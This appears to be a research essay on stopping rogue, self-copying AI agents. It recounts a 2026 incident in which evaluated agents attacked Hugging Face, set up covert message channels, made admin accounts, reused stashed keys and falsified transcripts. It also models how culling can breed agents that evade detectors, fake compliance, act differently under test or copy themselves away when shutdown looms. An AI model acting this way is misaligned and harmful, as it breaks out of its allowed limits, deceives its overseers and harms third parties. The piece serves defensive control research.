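The two tests together miss about ten of the 100 rogue instances, and these can matter more than the rest. If nine in ten instances stop within half an hour but the tenth runs for 100 hours, average survival is still over 10 hours and R is just above 1. Finding the missed instances sooner would then help far more than speeding up the reviews, which would have almost no effect. This calculation assumes that every new instance is equally likely to be missed. If successors inherit whatever made their parent hard to find, the problem is worse.

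### The Hugging Face incident

The best-documented test of detection so far came in July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking skills, with some safeguards switched off so that OpenAI could measure their full ability. They were supposed to work separately and without open internet access. According to OpenAI's technical report, most of the activity came from an unreleased research model trained to be persistent, and some came from GPT-5.6 Sol, a version of which OpenAI sells.

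METR sent two staff members to OpenAI to investigate, along with a third person from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them found a way to leave one another messages in a shared software store, where they posted over 70,000 messages and files. Roughly 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, mainly to try to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked.

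| July 2026 | Event | Days since the break-in |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | Agents break into Hugging Face's live systems | 0 |
| 13 | Hugging Face cuts off their access | 2 |
| 16 | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing who was behind it | 5 |
| 19 | A security alert leads OpenAI to investigate its own systems | 8 |
| 20 | OpenAI connects its agents with the attack and starts containing them | 9 |
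| 21 | OpenAI discloses its role | 10 |
| 23 | OpenAI has shut down the known workloads using that family of models | 12 |
| 29 | OpenAI finds and shuts down one more version of the model | 18 |

Hugging Face was the quicker of the two companies. *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that software using a language model sorted the company's security signals, and that several signals together revealed the break-in. The company then had AI agents reconstruct the attack from more than 17,000 recorded events, which took hours instead of days. It first tried commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the work because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so it ran GLM-5.2, an open model, on its own machines. Losing this option would be a real drawback of restricting open weights, and the episode gives companies a good reason to have a suitable model ready before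 an attack.

Two days is fast for a human security team working over a weekend, but it would be much too slow for the lineage in the earlier example, where an average survival of 48 hours gives an R of 4.8.

OpenAI had earlier chances to stop the agents. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) stresses the signs the company missed or failed to act on. In late May, an internal team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert and responders traced it to ExploitGym, but the on-call staff advised that the evaluation could continue. On 5 July, after the agents had overloaded the software store, OpenAI took it offline and cancelled their credentials. It resumed the tests two days later, and by 8 July agents had found another way to exchange messages. The leaders who handled the July alert hadn't understood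 why the messages mattered. The monitoring worked at least twice, but staff treated a failure of containment as a fault in one piece of software.

Attribution was slow partly because each company held only part of the evidence. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether the breach had affected its data. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), the link emerged when OpenAI found some Hugging Face credentials during its own investigation, asked Hugging Face to cancel them, and learned that it had already done so because the attacker had used them. A shared way of reporting stolen credentials, or identifiers for individual agents, might have saved several days.

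In the first hours of 20 July, OpenAI's responders stopped six groups of programs that agents had started, disabled 311 message stores and removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. They also stopped the tests, began rebuilding the affected systems and later locked away the model's weights. Hugging Face had closed the two entry routes, rebuilt its compromised machines and replaced the affected credentials.

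It is unclear how much these measures contributed to the attack's decline. Wijk and colleagues found that activity peaked on 11 July, and many of the agents' runs ended early the next day for reasons the investigators could not establish. Activity inside OpenAI's own network continued until 19 July.

Confirming that nothing remained was also difficult. On 19 July, agents running on a different model found secret keys that earlier agents had left in storage and used them to regain administrator access. A search for running instances would not have found those keys. Records of agents' actions are also less reliable if agents can affect them. About 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues evaluated contained falsified passages, all of them small.

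OpenAI removed the software store from its research environment and restricted network access to close off the source of the problem, but the test itself was also part of that source. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models, and that 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board were among these. Agents that could not solve a task honestly kept looking for other ways to succeed. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against users' intentions, left test environments or faked results. METR wants outside investigators of the worst cases to be able to run the models and examine their training data, which seems necessary if the cause may lie in training.

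These agents were a group under evaluation, not an evolving population. OpenAI's software started every agent, and their number rose when OpenAI launched new batches. Agents passed techniques and credentials to each other in messages, but nobody has shown that agents with some inherited trait left more successors. They were also easier to remove than an escaped lineage would be, because the models ran on OpenAI's machines and the company could switch them off.

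The legal consequences are unsettled. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, asks why nobody is charging OpenAI under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. He compares the case with the Morris worm of 1988, an experimental program that spread across the early internet. He also says the same attack by a Chinese company's model would have caused an international crisis. Hugging Face did not know which model was responsible during the five days between the two companies' announcements, so a government could have wrongly blamed a Chinese company.

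### What happened after botnet takedowns

The closest precedent for removing a population of rogue agents is the fight against botnets, networks of infected computers that criminals control remotely. Police and security companies usually attack the servers that send the commands.

| Botnet | Action against it | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Dridex | Servers disrupted in 2015 | Back within about a month, or merely slowed |
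| TrickBot | 94% of core servers taken down in October 2020 | Active again within days, and a leading threat within 11 months |
| Emotet | Servers shut down in January 2021 | Back after 10 months |
| Qakbot | Malware removed from 700,000 computers in 2023 | Experts expected it to return |

Dark Reading's *Dridex Botnet Still Alive And Kicking* reports that researchers disagreed about whether the action against Dridex had interrupted the botnet at all. The 94% figure for TrickBot comes from Ladutska, Trafimchuk and colleagues at the security company Check Point. SecurityWeek reported that TrickBot had resumed operations three days after Microsoft announced the takedown. The takedown still had some effect. One researcher told CyberScoop that new infections had fallen from thousands a day to hundreds.

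If a takedown removes 94% of a population, the remaining 6% can make up the loss in about four doublings, or about four days if it doubles daily. After a takedown, removal therefore has to continue fast enough to keep R below 1.

Emotet's return also shows the risk of dealing with one population at a time. Emotet had infected 1.6 million machines before its takedown, according to Dark Reading's *Takedowns Prove Temporary Tactic in Cybercrime Fight*, and it came back with different encryption and additional commands. Ladutska and colleagues noticed that TrickBot was distributing the new Emotet. TrickBot had itself survived a takedown, and its role in rebuilding Emotet resembles the lineages in Cadotte's model that shrink alone but grow together.

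The international operation against Qakbot, led by the FBI, went further than most botnet takedowns because it removed the malicious code from the infected computers themselves (Schwartz, *Cybercrime Tremors*). This is the most useful precedent for rogue agents that run their own models, since they have no command server whose loss would disable them all. Agents that depend on a model provider are more like an ordinary botnet, and the provider can cut them off centrally.

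Police have also tried to discourage customers of services that knock websites offline for a fee. Several forces seized about 60 of the services' web domains in two waves, in December 2022 and May 2023. They also set up fake sites and ran campaigns on forums, according to Light Blue Touchpaper's *Taking Down Booters*. A takedown in 2018 had only short-lived effects.

These cases can't tell us how often attempts to shut down rogue agents would fail, because they are famous botnets, and botnets that never came back attract less attention. *Marked for Disruption* (Ife, Shen and colleagues, 2021) studied three operations that distributed malware and describes the record of takedowns as mixed. Botnets also had human criminals who could rent new servers and rewrite the code. A rogue lineage would need human helpers or agents able to do this themselves, so for now I expect it to recover less easily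 than TrickBot did.

### Last-resort options

If a dangerous AI had spread around the world, ordinary removal might be too slow. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a RAND paper by Vermeer (2025), examines three drastic measures the United States might take alone and at short notice. It assumes a rogue AI that threatens catastrophe, a far greater danger than any in the Hugging Face incident.

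One option is to explode nuclear weapons high above the ground so that the electromagnetic pulse damages electronics. Each explosion's strongest effects would cover only about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering the mainland United States would take 50 to 100 explosions, and covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150. The damage to computers is uncertain, because a windowless building with metal siding weakens the field tenfold and many data centres may be well shielded. The pulses could also badly damage the power grid that people depend on, and other nuclear powers could mistake the explosions for the start of a nuclear attack and retaliate.

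Another option is to shut down the internet. Disabling the system that translates website names into numerical addresses might be the most practical way, because nine of its twelve central operators are American. But stored copies of the addresses would keep much of the internet working for about a day, and a capable AI might not need the names. Cutting the physical connections would be harder still, because there are more than 1,500 exchange points by one count and over 600 active or planned submarine cables. A shutdown would disrupt finance, public safety and industrial control systems. At best it would contain the AI, and people would then have to organise its removal without the internet.

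Vermeer also considers using specialised AI tools against a rogue AI. Some would spread from machine to machine and delete it. Others, which he calls digital vermin, would copy themselves and use up the computing power it needs. He warns that people could lose control of such tools. Digital vermin seem especially unwise to me, because programs that copy and modify themselves while competing for computing power would be a second population under selection.

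He concludes that existing technical tools are unlikely to be reliable and that governments need to plan together before a crisis. Where authorities can identify the machines, he expects local measures, such as cutting power to a group of data centres, to do less damage. Governments could prepare now by agreeing with data centre owners on who may give the order and how quickly the owners must carry it out.

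## Whether culling favours agents that evade it

Removing rogue instances reduces their number, but it also affects which ones leave successors. If an inherited trait makes some instances harder to find, they will make up a growing share of the survivors, and a method that worked well at first will catch fewer and fewer. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry expect this in almost any attempt to control AI systems that can evolve. According to *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a summary of their April 2026 PNAS article from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, any imperfect control of reproduction selects most strongly for traits that allow escape from it. They compare this to how bacteria and pests evolve resistance to antibiotics and pesticides, and they want human control over AI reproduction to be centralised and complete.

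Nobody has complete control over machines that belong to other people. Whether partial control favours agents that evade it depends on how many evasive instances removal misses and how much evasion hinders them.

### The condition for evasion to spread

Suppose each instance would leave b successors if nobody interfered. Responders stop a share d of ordinary instances before they copy themselves, so an ordinary instance leaves b(1 − d) successors on average. Responders stop only a smaller share, d′, of the instances in an evasive variant. Evasion also has a cost, c, which is the share of successors an instance gives up in order to evade, perhaps because it copies itself less often to attract less attention. An evasive instance therefore leaves b(1 − c)(1 − d′) successors. The b cancels when we compare the two, and the evasive variant gains ground whenever

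(1 − c)(1 − d′) > 1 − d

As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose evasion reduces successors by 20% (c = 0.2), responders catch 10% of evasive instances (d′ = 0.1), and b is 1.5. The left side is then 0.72, so evasive instances increase their share of the population once responders remove more than 28% of ordinary instances. The last column shows how long an evasive variant would take to grow from one instance in 1,000 to half the population.

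| Ordinary instances removed | R of ordinary instances | R of evasive instances | Generations until half are evasive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.20 | 1.08 | never |
| 30% | 1.05 | 1.08 | about 245 |
| 50% | 0.75 | 1.08 | 19 |
| 70% | 0.45 | 1.08 | 8 |

In the first row, responders remove only 20% of ordinary instances, yet the evasive variant still grows more slowly than the ordinary one, because hiding slows its growth more than avoiding removal helps it. Imperfect control therefore does not always favour evasion. But at that removal rate, the ordinary variant still grows by a fifth in every generation. To make it shrink, responders have to remove more than a third of its instances, and at that level the evasive variant grows by 8% a generation.

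In the 50% row, culling would look like a success for a long time. The expected population falls from 1,000 instances to about seven by generation 22, then starts to grow again and passes 1,000 around generation 90. By then almost every instance is evasive, and the method that used to catch half of all instances catches a tenth.

Whether selection favours evasion more than any other trait depends on how severe the removal is. If responders remove a fraction d of ordinary instances, an instance that always evaded removal, without becoming worse at producing successors, would leave 1 / (1 − d) times as many successors as an ordinary one. That is 1.11 times as many if responders remove 10% of ordinary instances, twice as many if they remove half, and a hundred times as many if they remove 99%. If skill at earning money raised the number of successors by a fifth, selection would favour it more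 than evasion at 10% removal, but it would matter little by comparison at 99%.

In this example, responders would gain more by catching a few more evasive instances than by catching many more ordinary ones. If they caught just over one evasive instance in six, instead of one in ten, the evasive variant would shrink too.

### Evolutionary rescue

The table started with an evasive instance already present. If there is none, a rogue population that is dying out has limited time to produce one. Biologists call it *evolutionary rescue* when a population that would have died out recovers because a better-adapted variant spreads in time.

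Suppose 1,000 rogue instances have an R of 0.75. They leave 750 successors, which leave about 563, and so on, for a total of 3,000 later successors before the population is gone. If one successor in 1,000 turns out to be evasive, evasion has three chances to get started, on average. Most of these chances come to nothing. Although an evasive instance leaves 1.08 successors on average, its lineage has only about a 14% chance of lasting if the number of successors varies at random. The chance that at least one evasive lineage lasts is

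1 − e^(−3,000 × 0.001 × 0.14) = 1 − e^(−0.42) ≈ 34%

These numbers are also only an illustration. The next table varies the share of ordinary instances removed and keeps everything else the same.

| Ordinary instances removed | R of ordinary instances | Later successors | Chance that evasion takes hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.90 | 9,000 | 72% |
| 50% | 0.75 | 3,000 | 34% |
| 70% | 0.45 | 818 | 11% |
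| 90% | 0.15 | 176 | 2% |

Harsh removal gives an evasive variant a bigger advantage, but it also leaves fewer successors in which such a variant could arise. When no instance is evasive at the start, harsh removal is clearly safer, and the worst policy is one that makes the population decline slowly. Acting early also helps, because a smaller population produces fewer successors. If the population starts at 100 instances instead of 1,000, and half are removed in each generation, the chance that an evasive variant rescues the population is about 4%.

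Removing ordinary instances harshly no longer has this benefit if some instances are evasive from the start. If ten of the original 1,000 are evasive, the chance that at least one of their lineages lasts is about 78%, however thoroughly responders remove the other 990.

Small escapes add up. One escaped instance with an R of 0.75 leaves three successors in total on average, so a thousand separate escapes over several years give evasion the same 34% chance as one outbreak of a thousand. *Evolutionary AI Control* draws this lesson from infectious disease, where a pathogen that spreads poorly in a new host can still establish itself if it keeps crossing over, because each crossing gives it another chance to adapt.

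The least certain input is how often a successor turns out to be evasive. If the rate is one in a million, the chance of rescue in the 50% example falls to 0.04%, and if it is one in a hundred, the chance rises to more than 98%. No source discussed here has measured this rate for AI agents. It would be very low if evasion arose through random copying errors, but could be much higher if agents edit their own instructions.

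### Compliance as another way to avoid removal

In the cases discussed so far, an instance could avoid removal only by evading it. A permitted agent that an operator tests can also avoid removal by behaving as the operator wants. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, by Andrew Lo and Chaoyi Zhao of MIT, compares these two ways of avoiding removal in a model with four inherited types.

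The operator judges whether each agent is self-directed, meaning that it uses its resources only to copy itself. If the operator judges an agent to be self-directed, it cuts the agent's number of successors by a share π. When π is 1, the agent leaves no successors. The operator misjudges honest agents of either kind with probability ε. In the table, k is what an agent loses by complying, and c with a subscript is what it loses by using a form of evasion.

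| Type | What it does | Successors, relative to an unpenalised self-directed agent |
|---|---|---|
| Self-directed | Puts all its resources into copying itself | 1 − (1 − ε)π |
| Compliant | Spends a share k of its resources on helping people | (1 − k)(1 − επ) |
| Display | Stays self-directed but pays c_D to look compliant | 1 − c_D |
| Escape | Pays c_E to copy itself outside the channels people control | 1 − c_E |

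Compliance beats self-direction if (1 − k)(1 − επ) is greater than 1 − (1 − ε)π. Rearranging this gives a lower bound on the penalty:

π > k / (1 − 2ε + kε)

Compliance also has to beat display and escape, which avoid the penalty completely. This gives an upper bound:

π < (min(c_D, c_E) − k) / (ε(1 − k))

A penalty below the lower bound is too weak to outweigh what agents lose by complying. The upper bound exists because the operator sometimes penalises compliant agents by mistake. A heavier penalty means each mistake harms those agents more, while agents that only look compliant lose nothing.

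In Lo and Zhao's example, compliance reduces an agent's growth factor by 10%, display by 15% and escape by 20%, and the operator misjudges 10% of agents. Compliant agents then grow fastest only if the penalty is between about 0.123 and 0.556. The table gives each type's growth factor on the same relative scale.

| Type | Penalty of 0.1 | Penalty of 0.3 | Penalty of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-directed | 0.910 | 0.730 | 0.190 |
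| Compliant | 0.891 | 0.873 | 0.819 |
| Display | 0.850 | 0.850 | 0.850 |
| Escape | 0.800 | 0.800 | 0.800 |
| Fastest-growing | Self-directed | Compliant | Display |

The formulas support better tests at least as much as they support mild penalties. With the same costs, the upper bound on the penalty disappears once the operator misjudges fewer than about 5.6% of agents, and selection then favours compliance even if the penalty is complete removal. At an error rate of 27% or more, no penalty favours compliance. The upper bound depends only on false alarms, so if an operator makes a detector more sensitive by accepting more of them, the highest penalty that still favours compliance falls.

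At a penalty of 0.9, display grows only 3.8% faster per generation than compliance, so it would take about 124 generations to go from 1% to half of a population of the two types. A generation in the model is one cycle of training and deployment, which lasts months to a year, so the change would take decades. Agents that copied themselves every ten minutes would make the same change in less than a day.

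No penalty favours compliance if looking compliant costs less than complying. The types in the model are fixed and don't reason about the penalty. Lo and Zhao present their thresholds as theoretical conditions, not forecasts, and the costs in the example are invented.

Thousands of years of breeding have made farm animals easier to control, which shows that culling can produce obedience. According to the summary from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, Müller and colleagues respond that breeders selected animals for traits unrelated to people's ability to control their reproduction. Developers, by contrast, select AI systems for intelligence, which also makes the systems better at deceiving people and escaping control. In Lo and Zhao's terms, the cost of display falls as agents become more capable. In their example, a drop from 15% to about 11% is enough to leave no range in which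 compliance wins.

Boudry's more conditional view in Quillette fits this arithmetic better than a rule that imperfect control always favours escape. But it gives little reassurance about rogue instances. A permitted agent can comply and still leave successors, but a rogue instance can comply only by stopping, because it has no permission to run. Compliant variants therefore can't win out among rogue instances, and only the drawbacks of evasion itself and the chance of getting caught limit evasion.

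### Evidence from organisms and programs

The strongest evidence that culling favours evasion comes from medicine and farming. *Evolutionary AI Control* notes that antibiotics can clear susceptible bacteria but leave resistant ones to cause later infections, and that tumours can shrink under chemotherapy but grow back from drug-tolerant cells. ARIA, a British research funding agency, says in *Predicting Evolution* that farm pests can evolve resistance to pesticides faster than people can replace them.

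These cases apply only partly to AI agents. An infection can contain billions of bacteria, so even a very rare resistance mutation is likely to turn up, whereas the shrinking rogue population in the example leaves 3,000 successors. But an agent may be able to write the change it needs instead of waiting for a chance mutation, as bacteria must. Organisms also don't always find a way around a control. Vaccination eradicated smallpox before any strain evolved to escape the vaccine. *Steering and controlling evolution* (Lässig, Mustonen and Nourmohammad, 2023) reviews interventions against evolving microbes and cells, and treats suppressing escape as one of the things a control can do.

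An experiment with digital organisms is closer to the culling of AI agents. These are small programs that copy themselves, sometimes with random changes, and compete for resources inside a computer. Charles Ofria's account of the experiment appears in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of 32 anecdotes from researchers. Programs that performed certain tasks ran faster and so copied themselves faster. Ofria was studying how organisms evolve to withstand harmful mutations, and he wanted to prevent gains in copying speed that would confuse the result. Whenever a mutation occurred, his system paused, measured the mutant's copying speed in an isolated test environment, and deleted the mutant if it was faster than its parent.

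Copying speeds stayed level at first and then began to rise. Ofria found that the test environment always supplied the same inputs, and that some programs had evolved to stop copying themselves when they received those inputs. The system therefore left them alone, even though outside the test they copied themselves faster than their ancestors.

Ofria then gave the test environment random inputs with the same distribution as those in the normal environment. This helped, but copying speeds kept improving because programs evolved to perform the useful tasks only some of the time. A program that performed a task half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test.

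That gamble worked because the system tested a program only when it mutated. A new variant faced the test only once, and its exact copies kept the advantage in every later generation. If a variant has an even chance of passing and then grows 5% faster than the rest, it makes up for the risk in about 15 generations. Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking copying speeds along each lineage and deleting any organism, while it was running, that would otherwise have outpaced its ancestors.

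The programs could not reason or intend anything, so the experiment shows that culling by itself can produce behaviour that looks like deception. But conditions were unusually favourable to evasion. A program that stopped in the test environment suffered no disadvantage outside it, and the system deleted every mutant that showed a higher speed. With c near zero and d near one, selection was almost certain to favour evasion. The collection consists of results that surprised researchers, so we can't use it to estimate how often people cull digital organisms without breeding evasion.

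*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* also describes GenProg, a system that evolves repairs for faulty software, which had to keep its programs within a limit on processor time. It produced programs that slept forever, because sleeping didn't count as using the processor. Researchers eventually closed loopholes like this one by changing how they scored programs or by forbidding certain behaviour. They could inspect every program, which responders can't do with rogue agents on other people's machines.

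Evidence from current AI models is less direct. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* cites research in which strong penalties for visible misconduct led reasoning models to hide the misconduct instead of stopping.

### Inherited and reasoned evasion

Evasion can come from an inherited habit that happens to protect an instance, or from an instance working out that someone intends to stop it. An inherited habit doesn't require intelligence. Müller and colleagues give the example of the rabies virus, which evolved to manipulate the mammals it infects.

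Reasoned evasion doesn't require selection. Suppose every instance in a population has the same weights and instructions, and would copy its files to another machine if it noticed a shutdown order. Some of the systems that Pan and colleagues tested did much the same when they noticed that people intended to shut them down. Culling removes the instances that, by bad luck, don't notice in time, but the survivors' successors are no better at evading than the survivors were. The covariance in the Price equation is therefore zero. Culling didn't produce this evasion, and stopping the culling wouldn't end it.

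An agent that avoids removal can record how it did so. If its successors inherit the record, they don't have to work out the method themselves, so lineages that keep such records survive more often. Culling can also favour a variant whose instructions make it slightly more likely to think about avoiding removal, even if each instance has to devise its own method.

Learning of this kind could make evasion spread much faster than selection alone would. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026), a companion to their paper on coevolution, compares three ways a population can adjust after its surroundings change. If it relies on natural selection, it has to wait for members that already behave suitably to multiply, which can take arbitrarily long if they are rare enough. If successors inherit what agents learn, the time no longer depends on how rare the suitable members are. If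 learning works well enough, adjustment is faster still when agents generate several variants of themselves, evaluate them and keep the best. In the most favourable case, the gain from doing this grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of variants, so raising the number from 10 to 100 about doubles the gain. On harder problems the gain approaches a ceiling.

Lo and Zhao show that if agents evaluate their variants against the wrong target, trying more variants only brings them to the wrong behaviour sooner, even while their measured performance improves. Their model doesn't include removal, but the result applies to any removal test that an agent can pass without becoming safer. In the earlier example with 50% removal, an evasive variant needed 19 generations to go from one instance in 1,000 to half the population. Agents that could try variants of themselves against the same detector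 might need only one or two generations.

An operator could find out which kind of evasion is present by running the same removal test on fresh instances of the original version and on descendants of the survivors. If both groups evade equally often, the culling has not bred the evasion. If 5% of fresh instances and 15% of descendants evade, testing about 200 of each would be enough to make chance an unlikely explanation. The operator could then give the descendants' memory files to fresh instances. If their evasion rate rises to 15%, the files carry the trait. If it stays at 5%, the difference must lie in the weights, code or instructions.

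In their reply to Boudry, Müller and colleagues treat deception as dangerous whether it evolved or came from training. That is reasonable as a claim about harm, but the source of the deception matters a great deal to the operator. Clearing every successor's memory would remove a trick passed on through notes, but it would not stop a model that works the trick out afresh each time.

### When culling does not breed evasion

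Culling cannot favour evasion if instances don't differ in how easy they are to detect, or if their successors don't inherit the difference. For example, a detector may miss one instance in ten only because of the servers those instances run on. Their successors on other servers are then no more likely to escape detection than other instances.

The number of evasive instances can fall even if inheritance doesn't stop completely. In the example with 50% removal, the evasive variant leaves 1.08 successors per instance, so its numbers shrink if more than about 7% of those successors lack the trait. Its share of the dwindling population would still grow unless more than about 31% lacked it.

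Removal also does not favour evasion if it happens before any instance has copied itself, because there are no successors to inherit the trait. A company may be able to do this on its own machines by quarantining every unauthorised copy before it can act. The quarantine need not be perfect. If responders caught 90% of evasive instances in time, evasive instances would leave an average of only 0.12 successors each. Selection would still favour them over ordinary instances that responders always caught, but their lineage would almost certainly die out within a few generations. Control has to keep R below 1 for every variant that is likely to arise, which is demanding, but less so than the complete control that Müller and colleagues ask for.

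Removing instances that have finished copying themselves doesn't favour evasion either, but only because it doesn't change how many successors they leave. Between these extremes, culling favours instances that copy themselves sooner. If responders remove 5% of instances every hour, 60% of those that need ten hours to make a copy survive long enough to do so, compared with 77% of those that need five. If responders remove 20% an hour, 11% and 33% survive long enough. Faster removal increases the advantage of copying early from about 1.3 times to about three times, unless rapid copying also makes an instance easier to notice.

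Finally, evasive agents may produce too few successors to spread. In the example, an evasive variant would shrink in number if evasion reduced the successors it produced by more than 26%. If the reduction exceeded 44%, the variant would also shrink relative to ordinary instances, even with responders removing half of those.

Palisade's tests allow a rough estimate of one such disadvantage. An agent that relies on a model provider could avoid suspension by switching to a small model that it runs itself. Agents running on Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81% of the tests, compared with 33% for agents running on a Qwen model with 27 billion parameters. If the number of successors were proportional to these rates, switching would reduce an agent's successors by about 59%. Even if the agent then avoided removal completely, switching would leave it with more successors only if providers were suspending more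 than 59% of the agents using their models before those agents copied themselves. That threshold will fall as small open models catch up.

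## Designing removal so that evasion does not pay

An operator can influence three quantities that determine whether removal makes evasion spread: how often evasive variants arise, how much evasion reduces an instance's number of successors, and how much less often responders catch evasive instances than ordinary ones. The table shows small changes to the earlier example of evolutionary rescue. In that example, responders remove half of the ordinary instances but only a tenth of the evasive ones, evasion reduces successors by 20%, and one successor in 1,000 is evasive.

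| Change to the example | Quantity it alters | R of evasive instances | Chance that evasion takes hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 1.08 | 34% |
| Half as many instances escape | Supply of variants | 1.08 | 19% |
| One successor in 10,000 is evasive | Supply of variants | 1.08 | 4% |
| Evasion reduces successors by 30% | Cost of evasion | 0.95 | 0% |
| Responders catch 20% of evasive instances | Gap in detectability | 0.96 | 0% |

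Reducing the supply of variants improves the odds, but a modest change in either of the other quantities pushes R below 1, which ends every evasive lineage. Nobody knows how close real agents are to that threshold, so working on all three quantities would be safer than relying on one.

### Fewer chances for evasion to arise

Fixing whatever lets instances escape reduces the supply of variants. It also helps against agents that can work out how to avoid removal, while most of the other measures work poorly against them. It doesn't affect selection among instances that have already escaped, so someone still has to remove those.

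Acting while the population is small also leaves fewer instances that could become evasive. Suppose ten instances escape. If responders immediately start removing half of each generation, evasion has about a 0.4% chance of taking hold. If they wait ten generations, which is less than two hours when each generation takes ten minutes, the ten instances become about 577 and the chance rises to 21%. That figure doesn't count any evasive instances that arose during the wait.

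### Retiring whole lineages

If responders remove all the relatives of a caught instance, the gap in detectability matters less as a lineage grows. If they have an independent 10% chance of catching each evasive instance, they will catch at least one member of a lineage of ten about 65% of the time, and of a lineage of 30 about 96% of the time. But if the whole lineage has inherited a trick that hides it completely from the detector, the chances are not independent, and a larger lineage is no easier to catch.

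A single alarm is a poor reason to shut down a large lineage. If the detector wrongly flags 1% of legitimate instances, a legitimate lineage of 100 has a 63% chance of at least one alarm. Waiting for five alarms reduces the chance of wrongly shutting down that lineage to about 0.35%, while an evasive lineage of 100 still has a 98% chance of reaching five.

*Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* (Rainey, 2023) describes an experiment with bacteria that shows how removing whole groups can counter selection within them. Researchers put two strains, one glowing green and one red, into 60 small wells. The green cells grew faster. Every 48 hours, the researchers discarded 30 of the communities and used samples from each of the other 30 to start two new ones. Green cells had taken over every community after 35 rounds when the researchers chose at random which to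 discard, but mixed communities persisted when they discarded those furthest from an equal mix of colours.

An operator could similarly judge lineages by what their members do as a group, such as how many unauthorised copies they make in total. The comparison is limited because the wells kept the communities apart, whereas agents can pass a trick to an unrelated lineage through a shared file or published code. Agents might also fake the behaviour they are judged on, which the cells couldn't do with their colour.

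Retiring a lineage requires knowing which instances belong to it. The lineage records and signed, revocable variants that Rana and Singh propose would make this possible for permitted agents, but a rogue instance can delete the evidence of its parentage. If agents know the rule and can plan, retiring whole lineages may also give honest instances a reason to hide a rogue relative. The operator could weaken that incentive by restarting the lineage's legitimate work from a clean template.

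### Independent tests and tests kept in reserve

Adding a second test can change all three quantities. Suppose it works on a different principle and catches half of the instances that get past the first. An instance that evades only the first test then leaves 0.54 successors on average instead of 1.08. Evading both tests takes two tricks, and if each arises independently in one successor in 1,000, both arise together in one in a million. If each trick also reduces successors by 20% and leaves a 10% chance of getting caught by the test it targets, an instance with both leaves 0.78 successors on average, so its lineage dies out.

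Doctors learned from treating tuberculosis that combining drugs can reduce resistance. In 1950, Britain's Medical Research Council published a trial of streptomycin, the first antibiotic that worked against the disease. Resistant bacteria appeared in 33 of 49 patients who took it alone, but in only 5 of 48 who also took a second drug, para-aminosalicylic acid.

Tuberculosis bacteria depend on random mutations and rarely exchange genes, so one cell almost never becomes resistant to both drugs at once. Agents may find it easier to evade two tests. Stuff reports that Müller, Steels and Szathmáry argue that a language model could predict which functions it needs to survive and replicate, then find and incorporate code for them, much as many other bacteria pick up useful genes from their neighbours. If one agent publishes a way past the first test and another publishes a way past the second, a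 third can use both. An agent that plans might also find a single way past both tests, such as moving to a machine where nobody runs either. Tests that use different evidence from different organisations, such as network traffic and payment records, are probably harder to defeat together than two programs that read the same log.

An operator should also reserve some tests whose results never affect which agents are copied. Passing these tests does not earn an agent extra successors, so cheating on them gives it no selective advantage. The operator can therefore use them to detect when it is selecting for skill at passing the other tests.

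Removing the variants that failed the reserved test would make selection favour variants that evade that test too. It would be better to go back to an older version, repair the tests that decide copying and prepare a new reserved test. Monitors that read a model's reasoning are good candidates for reserved tests, given the evidence that models learn to hide misconduct when training penalises them for revealing it in their reasoning. Reserving a test doesn't help against an agent that recognises tests and behaves well in all of them, because such an agent can evade a test without having been selected for doing so.

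### Leaving susceptible rivals alive

Farmers and cancer doctors sometimes slow the evolution of resistance by sparing some of the organisms they want to control.

Bt crops carry genes from a soil bacterium that make them produce a toxin that kills insects. In the *high-dose/refuge* strategy, the crop contains enough toxin to kill insects with one copy of a resistance gene, and farmers plant refuges of ordinary crops nearby. The rare insects with two copies survive, but they mostly mate with susceptible insects from the refuges. The offspring of these matings inherit only one copy, so the crop kills them.

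*Insect resistance to Bt crops* (Tabashnik, Brévault and Carrière, 2013) reviewed 77 studies from five continents. Some populations of five of 13 major pest species had become resistant, up from one species in 2005. Most populations were still susceptible, and the evidence supported the prediction that plentiful refuges delay resistance.

Refuges work because insects mate, which agents don't. An evasive instance can pass its whole method to every successor, so sparing ordinary rogue instances would not dilute it and would produce more new variants. The high dose is more useful because, if evasion develops in steps, removing partial evaders stops them from taking the next step. However, an agent that plans could write all the steps at once.

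Adaptive cancer therapy relies on competition between drug-sensitive and drug-resistant tumour cells. Without treatment, the resistant cells often grow more slowly. Doctors therefore pause treatment when the tumour has shrunk and resume it when the tumour has grown again. During the pause, the sensitive cells hold back the resistant ones. In 2022, Jingsong Zhang and colleagues at the Moffitt Cancer Center reported a small trial in advanced prostate cancer. The disease took a median of 33.5 months to progress in 17 patients on adaptive therapy, compared with 14.3 months in 16 on standard treatment. The researchers did not assign patients at random, so the true benefit is uncertain.

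This would be a bad way to treat rogue agents. Tumour cells compete for space and nutrients in one body, but a rogue instance on one computer does little to hinder an instance on another. If responders in the rescue example held the ordinary population at 1,000, an average of one evasive successor would arise per generation, and the chance of a lasting evasive lineage would reach about 50% in five generations. Competition is more useful in a pool with a fixed number of places, because compliant agents that are permitted to run can fill the places that evasive ones would need.

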